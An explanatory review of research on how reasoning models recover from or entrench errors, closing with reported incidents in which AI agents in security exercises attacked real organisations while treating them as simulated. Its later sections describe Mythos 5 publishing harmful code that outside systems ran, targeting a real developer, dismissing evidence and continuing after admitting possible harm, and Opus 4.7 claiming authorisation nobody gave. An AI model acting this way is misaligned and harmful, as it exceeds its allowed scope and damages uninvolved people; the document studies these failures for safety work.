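These results are good evidence against the simple argument that every error is permanent. But von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved, so each model was able to find the right answer again. Another model wrote the false steps, and the change of style may have made them easier to notice. The models sometimes wrote "Wait" even after a correct inserted step.

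### Why a false framing is harder to repair

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found that models recovered much less well when the reasoning started out on the wrong question. For example, one problem asked for the value of a polynomial at 8, and the inserted reasoning solved a similar problem about its value at 6. When asked directly, the models could usually identify that such reasoning addressed a different question. But when the same text appeared as the start of their own reasoning, they tended to continue it, and their accuracy fell sharply.

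The researchers read 30 failures in which the largest model was given the opening of a completely irrelevant chain of reasoning and continued it. In 29 of them, the model re-examined its work at least once, but checked only details within the irrelevant problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted text helped, but after a complete chain about a similar question, accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

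Von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step and left the model's earlier, correct work in place, whereas Yang and colleagues replaced the reasoning from the beginning. One of von Recum and colleagues' tests also suggests that the kind of disruption matters. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early disruption raised recovery by 20.5 percentage points if the inserted text was about another topic, but by only 0.9 points if it was a wrong step. The models apparently needed little help to question a wrong step. Both studies used open models that are weaker than today's best, so their recovery rates may be out of date.

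A model can catch an arithmetic slip because a second calculation will probably disagree with the first. If it has written that 17 × 6 is 112, working out the product again gives 102. But suppose it is pricing an order from last year's price list, which it mistakes for the current one. However many times it adds up the prices, it can get the same total. It would get that agreement whether or not the list was current, so the agreement is no evidence that the list is current.

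Even rare errors can dominate a long task if the model seldom corrects them. As an invented example, suppose that at each step a slip begins with probability 0.01 and is repaired with probability 0.2, while a false framing begins or ends with probability 0.001. After 100 steps, there is a 5 percent chance that a slip is affecting the reasoning and a 9 percent chance that a false framing is. After 1,000 steps, the chance is still 5 percent for a slip but has risen to 43 percent for a false framing.

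In Rahman and colleagues' study of real agent runs, correct steps often followed wrong ones, but the agent never solved the task in 69.5 percent of the runs with an identifiable first mistake. The annotators judged each step on the evidence available to the agent at the time, so a step could count as correct even if it built on an earlier mistake. The first mistake was most often in reasoning or planning. Many of the later invalid commands and repeated actions resulted from earlier errors.

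Feedback from the environment seemed to matter more than whether agents noticed their own mistakes. Software-engineering agents overlooked 76 percent of their first mistakes, yet they solved the task in 72 percent of these runs because failing tests and error messages exposed problems they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task in only 19 percent of runs, often without a test to confirm whether a fix had worked. The tasks also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. *ASIWorld* (2026) found a similar pattern in a survival game, where most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but overlooked details and final steps when no error message prompted them. A false framing may never trigger such a message. In 84 percent of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last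 step looked correct.

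## Does more thinking correct a first guess or entrench it?

A model that starts from a false framing can check its work many times without questioning the framing. But each extra step is another chance to notice the problem, and developers train reasoning models to think at length because it improves their answers. In a single case it is hard to tell whether thinking has helped, because a model that grows more confident in its first guess may have found good reasons for it. Over many cases, however, probability theory limits how predictable these changes in confidence should be.

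### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning an election and is about to see a poll. The poll will favour the candidate with probability 0.7 if she is going to win and 0.2 if she is going to lose, which makes a favourable poll exactly as likely as an unfavourable one. By Bayes' rule, a favourable poll should raise the forecast to 84 percent and an unfavourable one should lower it to 36 percent. The average of the two is the forecast he started with:

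0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.60

A rational reasoner expects to change its mind but cannot predict in which direction, on average. This is called the martingale property. If the forecaster expected the poll to raise his forecast on average, he would already have a reason to raise it.

Belief entrenchment breaks this rule in a particular way. Beliefs that start high tend to rise further, and beliefs that start low tend to fall. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured this by fitting a straight line to many changes of belief:

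change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. If b is a starting belief, Δb is the change that follows, and a bar marks an average over all cases, the formula is

M = Σ (Δb − Δb̄)(b − b̄) / Σ (b − b̄)²

The martingale property requires a score of zero. If beliefs of 0.7 rise by 0.02 on average and beliefs of 0.3 fall by 0.02, the score is 0.04/0.4, or 0.1.

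The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and a machine-learning conference. For the conference questions, the model read a paper's abstract and reviews, then decided whether to accept it. Each model thought step by step under three conditions: no special instructions, advice to doubt its own opinions, and orders to argue only for what it already believed. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

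Of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, 51 had positive scores. Each score describes a single step, so the effect can build up over repeated steps. The last column below shows where a belief of 60 percent would end up after ten steps if the slope stayed the same and a belief of 50 percent didn't change.

| Subject | Average score per step | A 60% belief after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
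| Forecasting | 0.037 | 64% |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 73% |
| Value questions | 0.103 | 77% |

All three negative scores came from paper review with instructions to argue only for the existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. The published average for paper review seems to have been calculated without their minus signs. With the signs included, the 18 scores average 0.057. Advice to doubt made little difference overall: scores averaged 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no instructions.

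Entrenchment was associated with worse forecasts. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. On the fitted trend, setups with a Martingale Score of zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those with a score of 0.04 did worse than 0.25. The association remained after the researchers controlled for differences between models, instructions and subjects, but they did not establish it for paper review alone.

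### Other reasons for a positive score

Overly cautious first estimates would also produce a positive slope. Suppose a model's first estimate is 60 percent when its information justifies 80, and 40 percent when its information justifies 20. If thinking then moves these estimates to 80 and 20, the slope is 0.4/0.2, or 2. The model has violated the martingale property because its first estimates were too close to 50 percent, and thinking has corrected them.

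Some of this may have happened in the experiment, because He and colleagues found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. But caution doesn't explain why setups with higher scores made worse forecasts, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. The comparison with forecasts also ignored the sign of each score, so it tested for predictable updating in either direction more than for entrenchment.

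Random errors in the first rating push the slope the other way. If a first rating is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower, which looks like a change of mind. Suppose starting beliefs vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are fresh each time. The errors alone then add

−0.1² / (0.3² + 0.1²) = −0.1

to the slope, enough to hide an effect as large as the one on value questions. But the rater scored all the steps of a chain in one go, so it may have repeated the same misjudgment from step to step, and a repeated error cancels out.

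Another problem with that procedure is that the rater could see the end of the reasoning when it scored the beginning. If the later steps influenced its early scores, those scores would lean toward the eventual conclusion and make the slope steeper. The researchers also told the rater to give its own opinion as an independent observer, so strictly the scores measure how the reasoning would sway a reader. They still correlated fairly well with the scores of two people who rated about 20 questions each (0.88 and 0.72).

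The experiment is good evidence that step-by-step reasoning in these models shifted a reader's opinion in a predictable direction. It is much weaker evidence about models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1 was the only such model among the six, and the least entrenched. He et al. say they did not study such models systematically.

### The hypothesis lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a stylised derivation of how entrenchment could arise. A model first picks a hypothesis, which is wrong with probability ε. It then writes its reasoning, and because the hypothesis is already in the context, each new token is more likely to support it than to contradict it. Finally, the model bases its confidence on how consistently the text supports the hypothesis. Confidence therefore rises with length, while accuracy stays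 at 1 − ε:

overconfidence = average confidence − (1 − ε)

If ε is 0.4 and the model's confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.95 as it reasons, its overconfidence grows from zero to 0.35 while its accuracy stays at 60 percent.

The result depends on the assumption that reasoning never replaces the first hypothesis. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes replace it, and their experiment shows this. They wrote 47 trick questions and asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer with different amounts of reasoning. It was right 46 percent of the time with no reasoning, 73 percent with two or three sentences, 65 percent with a structured solution and 74 percent when it explored several approaches and checked its work. Accuracy would not have risen from 46 to 74 percent if the model had always kept its first guess.

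The paper's figures on confidence are harder to use. Only 42 percent of the responses in the whole study were usable, and uncertain answers may have been more likely to drop out. The figures also conflict. For the longest reasoning, the paper reports an average calibration error of 0.015 and an overconfidence of 0.245, but the calibration error cannot be smaller than the overconfidence if both were calculated from the same answers. The derivation shows what would have to be true for thinking to do nothing but raise confidence, but this experiment does not show that it happens.

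### Questions the model cannot answer

Better evidence of harm comes from questions about facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions, without access to documents or a search engine, and varied how long the models thought. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

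For most models, longer thinking did not consistently make answers more accurate, and several gave more wrong answers. The largest increase was in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its share of wrong answers rose by about 25 percentage points between the lowest and highest reasoning effort. For 95 percent of the new errors, the model had declined to answer the same question at low effort.

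Longer thinking caused the extra errors, mainly by making the models more willing to guess. Question difficulty cannot explain the increase, because the models faced the same questions at every level of effort. The effect varied by model. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers when it thought longer, but in 93 percent of the improved cases on SimpleQA it had switched to declining rather than to the right answer.

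It is less clear whether the models' own reasoning convinced them of their guesses. In one example, gpt-oss-20b was trying to recall when a researcher had received an honour. At low effort it considered a few possibilities and gave up. At high effort it first wrote "maybe in 2005", then mentioned a CV and a website that it had no way to open, and later wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong.

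Zhao and colleagues also found that wrong answers first appeared earlier in the reasoning at high effort than at low effort. On SimpleQA, they appeared 45.7 percent of the way through at low effort and 17.2 percent at high effort. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, the figures were 68.2 and 26.3 percent. Wrong answers also recurred more often at high effort, frequently with invented support.

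The high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer first appeared about three times as far from the start, even though that was 17.2 percent of the way through rather than 45.7 percent. The text after that first mention grew the most, to roughly twelve times its former length. These comparisons are rough because the errors at each level came from partly different questions. A model that treats its own guess as evidence would express growing confidence in the added text. A model that has to keep thinking and has only one candidate answer would also keep returning to it, so the repetition alone doesn't distinguish the two.

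### Reflection in wrong answers

Reasoning models often pause to reconsider what they have written, and von Recum and colleagues found that such pauses often begin a recovery. But in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that chains of thought ending in a false answer contained 9.33 reflections on average, compared with 4.40 in chains ending in a correct one. They asked models about the technical documents that define how the internet works, so that they could check every claim. Words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" were also about twice as common in the chains that ended in a false answer.

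Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection reinforces errors. But the false and correct chains came from different questions, and a model is likely to reflect more on questions that are hard for it. The false chains were also 37 percent longer. Length explains only part of the difference in reflections, because the false chains still contained about 6.6 per thousand tokens, compared with about 4.3 in the correct ones.

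A fairer test would compare right and wrong chains about the same question. The researchers collected five answers to each question but kept only questions on which the model's answers largely agreed, so few such pairs remain. Chains for questions that contained false statements averaged 7.12 reflections, although they were only slightly longer than the correct chains. That also fits either explanation, since a false statement in the question can itself prompt reflection.

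They also edited chains of thought to correct an error, then let the model continue. Only 22.5 percent of these edits reversed the false conclusion. This is stronger evidence that errors persist, but it doesn't show that reflection causes them to persist. The model may have learned the fact wrongly in training, in which case it would have made the same mistake from a fresh start.

### When the answer settles

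If models only defended their first guess, they should have an answer almost immediately. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested this on school arithmetic by stopping two small models after each step of their reasoning and asking for the answer. After one step, both were right about 2 percent of the time. With the full reasoning, the smaller model was right 56 percent of the time and the larger one 49 percent. Of the problems each eventually solved, the smaller model could answer only 3.5 percent after the first step and the larger one 4.1 percent.

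The answers therefore depended on the reasoning. The models were Qwen 2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are not reasoning models, and the problems needed several calculations, so an early answer would have been surprising. But a model's answer to a factual or political question can be settled before it writes anything.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used a similar method on three reasoning models and harder problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. One sentence usually caused a jump in confidence, and the researchers call that sentence the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4, a Google model from 2026, often reached the commitment boundary after 13 to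 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

After the boundary, the models often wrote that they were checking or doubting their answer, but their confidence in it hardly changed. Before the boundary, many chains included one or more confident guesses that the model later dropped. On one set of mathematics problems, these chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

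The study by Scalena and colleagues shows that much reasoning is redundant once a model has found the right answer, but it cannot show how often checking corrects a model that has settled on a wrong one. The study kept only chains in which thinking had turned a wrong answer into a right one, so once the model had settled on the right answer, its checks had no error left to find. If a late check had corrected a wrong answer, confidence would have jumped at that check, and the method would have placed the boundary there.

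The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition problems. When they altered 20 percent of the numbers up to the boundary and dropped the rest of the text, the final answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs. When they altered 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text unchanged, it stayed the same in 95 percent. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27 and 72 percent.

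Garcia gives reason for caution about such tests, because models may simply copy an answer they find in the text. When Qwen 2.5-7B read a correct solution with a false last line, it gave the false answer every time, though the 32-billion-parameter version did so only 1 percent of the time. The text before a commitment boundary may already state the answer, in which case changing the later text would leave a correct copy in place. The later text still had some influence, since altering half its numbers changed the answer in 28 percent of runs.

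### Accepting contrary evidence

Entrenchment matters most when new evidence arrives. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses conversations where the right conclusion changes as facts come in. For example, a model might be told that an object has one property and that things with this property normally have a second. It should conclude that the object has the second property, then withdraw that conclusion if a later message says the object is an exception. The objects and properties have made-up names, so the model can't rely on remembered facts, and a program computes the correct answer after each message.

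The researchers measured confirmation bias as a gap in accuracy:

bias gap = accuracy when evidence supports the model's current belief − accuracy when evidence defeats it

The table shows the results for general rules with exceptions and for categories that pass their properties down to their members.

| Model | Thinking mode | Gap, rules with exceptions | Gap, categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0.94 | 0.25 |
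| Qwen3-32B | No | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | No | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The two rows for Qwen3-32B are the clearest evidence that thinking can reduce entrenchment, since the model and task are the same and only the thinking differs. But the pattern doesn't hold across models. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and had a large gap on rules with exceptions, while Gemma-4-31B had a small one without thinking. The study included only two reasoning setups, Qwen3-32B with thinking and GPT-5-mini.

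When evidence defeated its belief, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the evidence as weakening the conclusion in 95 percent of cases, but revised the conclusion in only 20 percent. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to act on what the model had recognised. The model may instead have applied a different rule, under which a weakened conclusion is less certain but still the best answer.

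Over whole conversations, GPT-5-mini did not seem stuck on its first answer. When the correct answer changed, it kept its first answer throughout in only 2 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for GPT-5.1. The wording of the test also matters. When the researchers asked about the effect of the evidence before asking for the conclusion, the gap for Qwen3-32B without thinking rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

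### Choosing what to test

In those conversations, the model was given the evidence without having to look for it. An agent usually has to decide what to look for, and it can keep a wrong guess by running only tests that the guess is likely to pass. In a 1960 study of this behavior in people, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something too specific, such as "even numbers going up by two", and proposed sets like 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so every such test came back positive. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake.

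Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models similar puzzles. On each of up to 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. The researchers counted how often the proposed numbers contradicted the guess. Three Qwen3 models played both with and without thinking:

| Model | Rules found, no thinking | Rules found, thinking | Tests against the guess, no thinking | Tests against the guess, thinking |
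|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

Thinking made all three models better at finding the rule but less likely to choose tests that went against their guess. They may have improved because they got better at interpreting results or coming up with new guesses. The strongest model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 73 percent of the rules, and about 40 percent of its tests went against its guess.

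The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test that fits the guess can refute it if the guess is too broad, so such a test is not always biased. If someone guesses "any increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 3, 5 fits the guess but gets a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues reply that most of their hidden rules are broad, which makes tests that don't fit the guess more useful in their tasks. That may not hold for an agent debugging a program, where the true cause can be narrower than its first guess.

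The results with the prompts they tried suggest that the choice of tests does matter. In one prompt, they told the model to take a property of its last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. With this prompt, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode found 61 percent of the rules, up from 41 percent, and the share of tests against its guess rose from 12 to 35 percent. Across the six thinking models, the average success rate rose from 42 to 56 percent with this prompt or a similar one.

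The habit also carried over to mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles it had played with the "opposites" prompt, then gave it competition problems and up to five more attempts whenever it was wrong. It eventually solved 60 percent of one set, up from 33 percent before training. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

### When longer thinking helps

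Whether more thinking corrects a first guess seems to depend most on whether the model already has the information it needs. Qwen3-32B could work out from the conversation whether an exception applied, but reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. Zhao and colleagues argue formally that extra computation by a fixed model cannot add information about facts that do not follow from any pattern, such as a stranger's birthday.

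On the questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 3 to 5 percentage points between low and medium effort. High effort more than doubled the length of its reasoning again but brought no further gain. On SimpleQA, however, its share of wrong answers rose by 9 points as it thought longer. Stopping the reasoning too early also hurts performance. Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the lower limit had often stopped them before they finished. Raising the limit to 2,048 brought no further improvement.

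When a model lacks the information to answer a question, the outcome depends on whether it declines or guesses. Longer thinking made gpt-oss-20b guess more and Grok-3 mini guess less, so training probably matters more here than the length of thinking. Reinforcement learning may help in other ways too, since the Qwen3 thinking models did not show the self-conditioning effect. But rewarding correct final answers does not encourage a model to decline a question when a lucky guess might score.

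The length of the reasoning also matters less than how the model uses it. A model can use thousands of tokens to repeat one candidate answer or to run a test that the answer might fail. Of the models with published data on these questions, the newest are GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4, and neither was tested for bias both with and without thinking. Nobody has published such a comparison for the strongest models of late 2026.

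## What happened when AI agents took the real internet for a simulation?

A model's wrong first guess about its whole situation can do great damage, because the model can then interpret every later fact to fit that guess. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) describes how Google's Gemini 3 Pro made such a guess while editing a newsletter about recent events in AI. Its instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model assumed that date was in the future. According to a summary of its reasoning, it decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and did not accept that OpenAI's GPT-5 existed.

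Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a similar case, in which the model accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery until it could look up current information, and then apologised. In February 2026, even when the model could look things up, its reasoning still sometimes dismissed genuine news reports as satire or a test, although its final answers were usually reasonable.

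The date was poor evidence of fiction. Developers collect a model's training data before releasing it, so real users always give it a date later than the end of that data. Such a date is therefore about as likely in real use as in a simulation (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Gemini 3's mistake mainly wasted time, but in 2026 several Claude models made related mistakes while breaking into other people's computers.

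### Security exercises with an open connection

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tests its models with exercises called capture the flag, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts for one set of exercises, built by an outside partner called Irregular, told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three cases in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. The four cases cover seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models explained their targets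 in different ways:

| Model | What it concluded about its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but included in the exercise | Lost access to the target |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Stopped its attack |

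Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 run the most worrying. The model published harmful code in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early in the run, at its 81st action, the model had written that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the code there would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution".

The agent again concluded that it was in a simulation, because the computers it reached showed a date in 2026 and it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates. The date was as weak a clue as it had been for Gemini 3. An unfamiliar issuer is a somewhat better clue, since test networks may issue their own certificates, but these certificates were genuine.

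The model never seriously reconsidered its conclusion that it was in a simulation. After finding a number of real websites, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' automated scanners installed its code, it took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. It treated evidence that the internet was real as evidence that the simulation was good, much as Hunter turned a correct bearing into its opposite.

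### The same evidence in context and in isolation

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence at all, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results that its tools had returned during the run, one at a time and without context, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. It did the same for the internal research model, using evidence from a period when that model was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

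| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Judged real when shown alone | 79% | 66% |
| Described as real during the run | 1% | 31% |
| Described as simulated during the run | 72% | 38% |
| Described as ambiguous during the run | – | 24% |
| No view expressed during the run | 27% | 7% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the separate copies had to answer a direct question, while the figures for the runs count only what the models wrote unprompted. The copies also had not read the statement that the exercise had no internet access, which gave the models in the runs a good reason to expect a simulation.

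That reason can justify the first few misreadings, but not hundreds of them. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 1,000 to 1 that whatever the model reaches is simulated, and that each result is three times as probable on the real internet. After one result the odds are still 333 to 1, so a sensible model would go on calling its surroundings simulated. After seven independent results they are

1,000 / 3⁷ ≈ 0.46

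and the real internet has become the better explanation. (The numbers are invented.)

When evidence suggested that they were on the real internet, the models assumed a bigger simulation. This auxiliary hypothesis can explain any result that seems to contradict it, because a perfect copy of the internet would return the same results as the real one. The choice between the two explanations therefore depends on their prior probabilities, and someone is far more likely to have misconfigured a network connection than to have built a working copy of the internet for one exercise.

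### Admissions that faded as the run went on

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, soon after the model committed to publishing the code, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged this possibility. That share fell to around 60 percent at action 170 and 15 percent by action 250. It was close to zero when the model published the code, around action 1,400, even though the model had by then seen far more evidence of the real internet than at the start.

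Part of the explanation may be compaction, a step in which the software replaces the model's context with a summary when it grows too long. The share of answers that admitted possible harm fell after the first compaction, around action 870. After the second, around action 1,690, it jumped to about 40 percent and then settled near 30. The outside world had not changed, so the jump must have come from the change in what the model could read. A summary can apparently either preserve or weaken a false framing, depending on what it includes.

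The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It admitted possible harm in 13 percent of its answers normally, and in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model then withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated in 56 percent of these cases, and stopped or narrowed its plans in only 7 percent.

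In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent. The question contained no information about the target, so it gave the model no reason to change its estimate. Even 5 percent is a high chance of attacking a stranger's system when a few checks could have reduced the uncertainty.

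Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, the tool's output described something real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive about whether the model was misreporting what it had worked out.

### Cues that changed the words but not the actions

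A model might ignore realistic evidence because it does not notice it. To test this, Anthropic edited the transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from two early points, with another model simulating the replies of outside systems. Anthropic added signs of the real internet, such as genuine certificate details, to some versions and signs of a simulation to others.

Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, signs that the environment was real raised the share of continuations that mentioned a possibly real target from about 11 to 88 percent. Noticing this evidence made no measurable difference to what the model did, as the share of continuations that carried on with unsanctioned actions stayed at about 45 percent. One continuation read "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

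Only a blunt statement worked. Anthropic added one line to a tool's output to state that the other computer was a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. No continuation then published the code by the original route, although 22 percent looked for a simulated way to publish it. The line may have worked because it explicitly ruled out a replica, the one explanation that ordinary signs of reality could not exclude.

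The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar gap between what a model said and what it did in a separate incident. During AISI's security exercises in July 2026, Mythos 5 targeted real people who had nothing to do with the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model tried to get harmful code into a project maintained by a real software developer, whom it called a "persona". AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

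Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied that run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by editing the summary the model received when its context was compacted. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the internet was real. With about four added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

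Other models behaved like Mythos 5 in this respect. Six of the seven models compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The exception was Opus 5.5, whose reasoning more often mentioned that it might be facing a test of its behaviour. When the question was only whether the developer was real, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol no longer showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

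Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In a typical one, Mythos 5 inferred that the developer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Human developers who use such assistants keep the same file, so it is almost no evidence either way. All the invalid arguments they identified favoured a simulated developer, whereas random errors would sometimes have favoured a real one.

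Anthropic and AISI shared findings as they worked, so their two investigations are not fully independent. They also ran their experiments in simulations, so a model that suspected it was in a simulation was right. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because the model recognised the simulation too often.

### The momentum effect

Mythos 5 may have continued its attack partly because it was already attacking. Anthropic tested this by inserting a user message that limited the task to the systems it explicitly named and forbade contact with any others. The message appeared either immediately before the model's next action or a few turns earlier:

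| Model turns after the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal-model runs. It resembles the self-conditioning effect that Sinha and colleagues measured in the running-total task, where models made more errors when their context already contained some. Here the turns after the reminder showed the model acting as if the rule did not apply, and a model that predicts a likely continuation would keep doing so. But an instruction might also have less effect because other text comes after it. Placing three harmless turns after the reminder would help separate the two explanations.

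A smaller study, *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), found a similar pattern in chatbots talking to simulated users with delusional ideas. The models correctly criticised claims they had affirmed in conversation when shown those claims separately. When instructed to be honest, they disagreed openly but went back to agreeing within a few turns. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but has not tested this, and tried most of the interventions on only one model. In another study, however, the models with better safety scores became more cautious as such chats went on, according to 404 Media.

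### A model that tested its guess and still got it wrong

Unlike Mythos 5, the internal research model systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. It had reached the public internet while looking for its assigned target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then used about 50,000 tokens on experiments and deliberation. A certificate matched the genuine one exactly, which pointed to the real internet, but a well-known public file store seemed to be missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

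Anthropic replayed this deliberation many times, and the model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75 percent of the replays. When the researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, it interpreted the evidence correctly and never attacked the targets in question. But it always went on to look for other targets that might be simulated.

The model had no approved way to give up. In another test, the instructions offered a command for ending the task, without penalty, if a fault had made it impossible. The model used the command within four turns in every replay that started when the target went down, and within ten turns in 40 percent of replays that started later, when it was deliberating about the internet. It may have used the command less often in the later replays because it had begun to develop a theory in which the task was still possible. The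 early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during its run, but another configuration error prevented it.

Late in the original run, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in 5.5 percent of replays. If the chance were the same and independent for each further ten actions, the model would have a 50 percent chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the replays that continued shared a fixed false belief, the model might never stop. Replacing the company's name with an invented one reduced the 5.5 percent rate to zero, while starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real raised it to 100 percent.

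The model was more willing than Mythos 5 to admit bias afterwards. It admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28 percent of them it changed its conclusion to say that the environment was real. But the question described how the model had explained away one side of the evidence, so some of the agreement may have been politeness.

### A real target and an imaginary permission

Opus 4.7 could recognise that a company was real and still say it was authorised to enter the company's system. Its assigned target was fictional, but it found a real company with a nearly identical name. When asked whether this company was real, it said yes 89 percent of the time. When asked whether it had authorisation to enter the company's system, it said yes 75 percent of the time, because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

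When Anthropic gave the model a registration record showing that the business was years old, it still acted against the site in about 67 percent of replays, compared with 69 percent without the record. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The notice and the note addressed the model's mistake, while the registration record addressed something the model already accepted.

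In replays, the model questioned who owned the site or who had authorised the attack only 1.5 percent of the time. When Anthropic asked it who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. As in the study by Yang and colleagues, where models checked details inside an irrelevant problem, the model almost never raised the right question on its own, even though it could answer it.

### Two accounts of the same runs

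In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It said that models that had read they had no internet access arguably had reasonable grounds to think the systems they found were simulated. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company was also blaming motivated reasoning.

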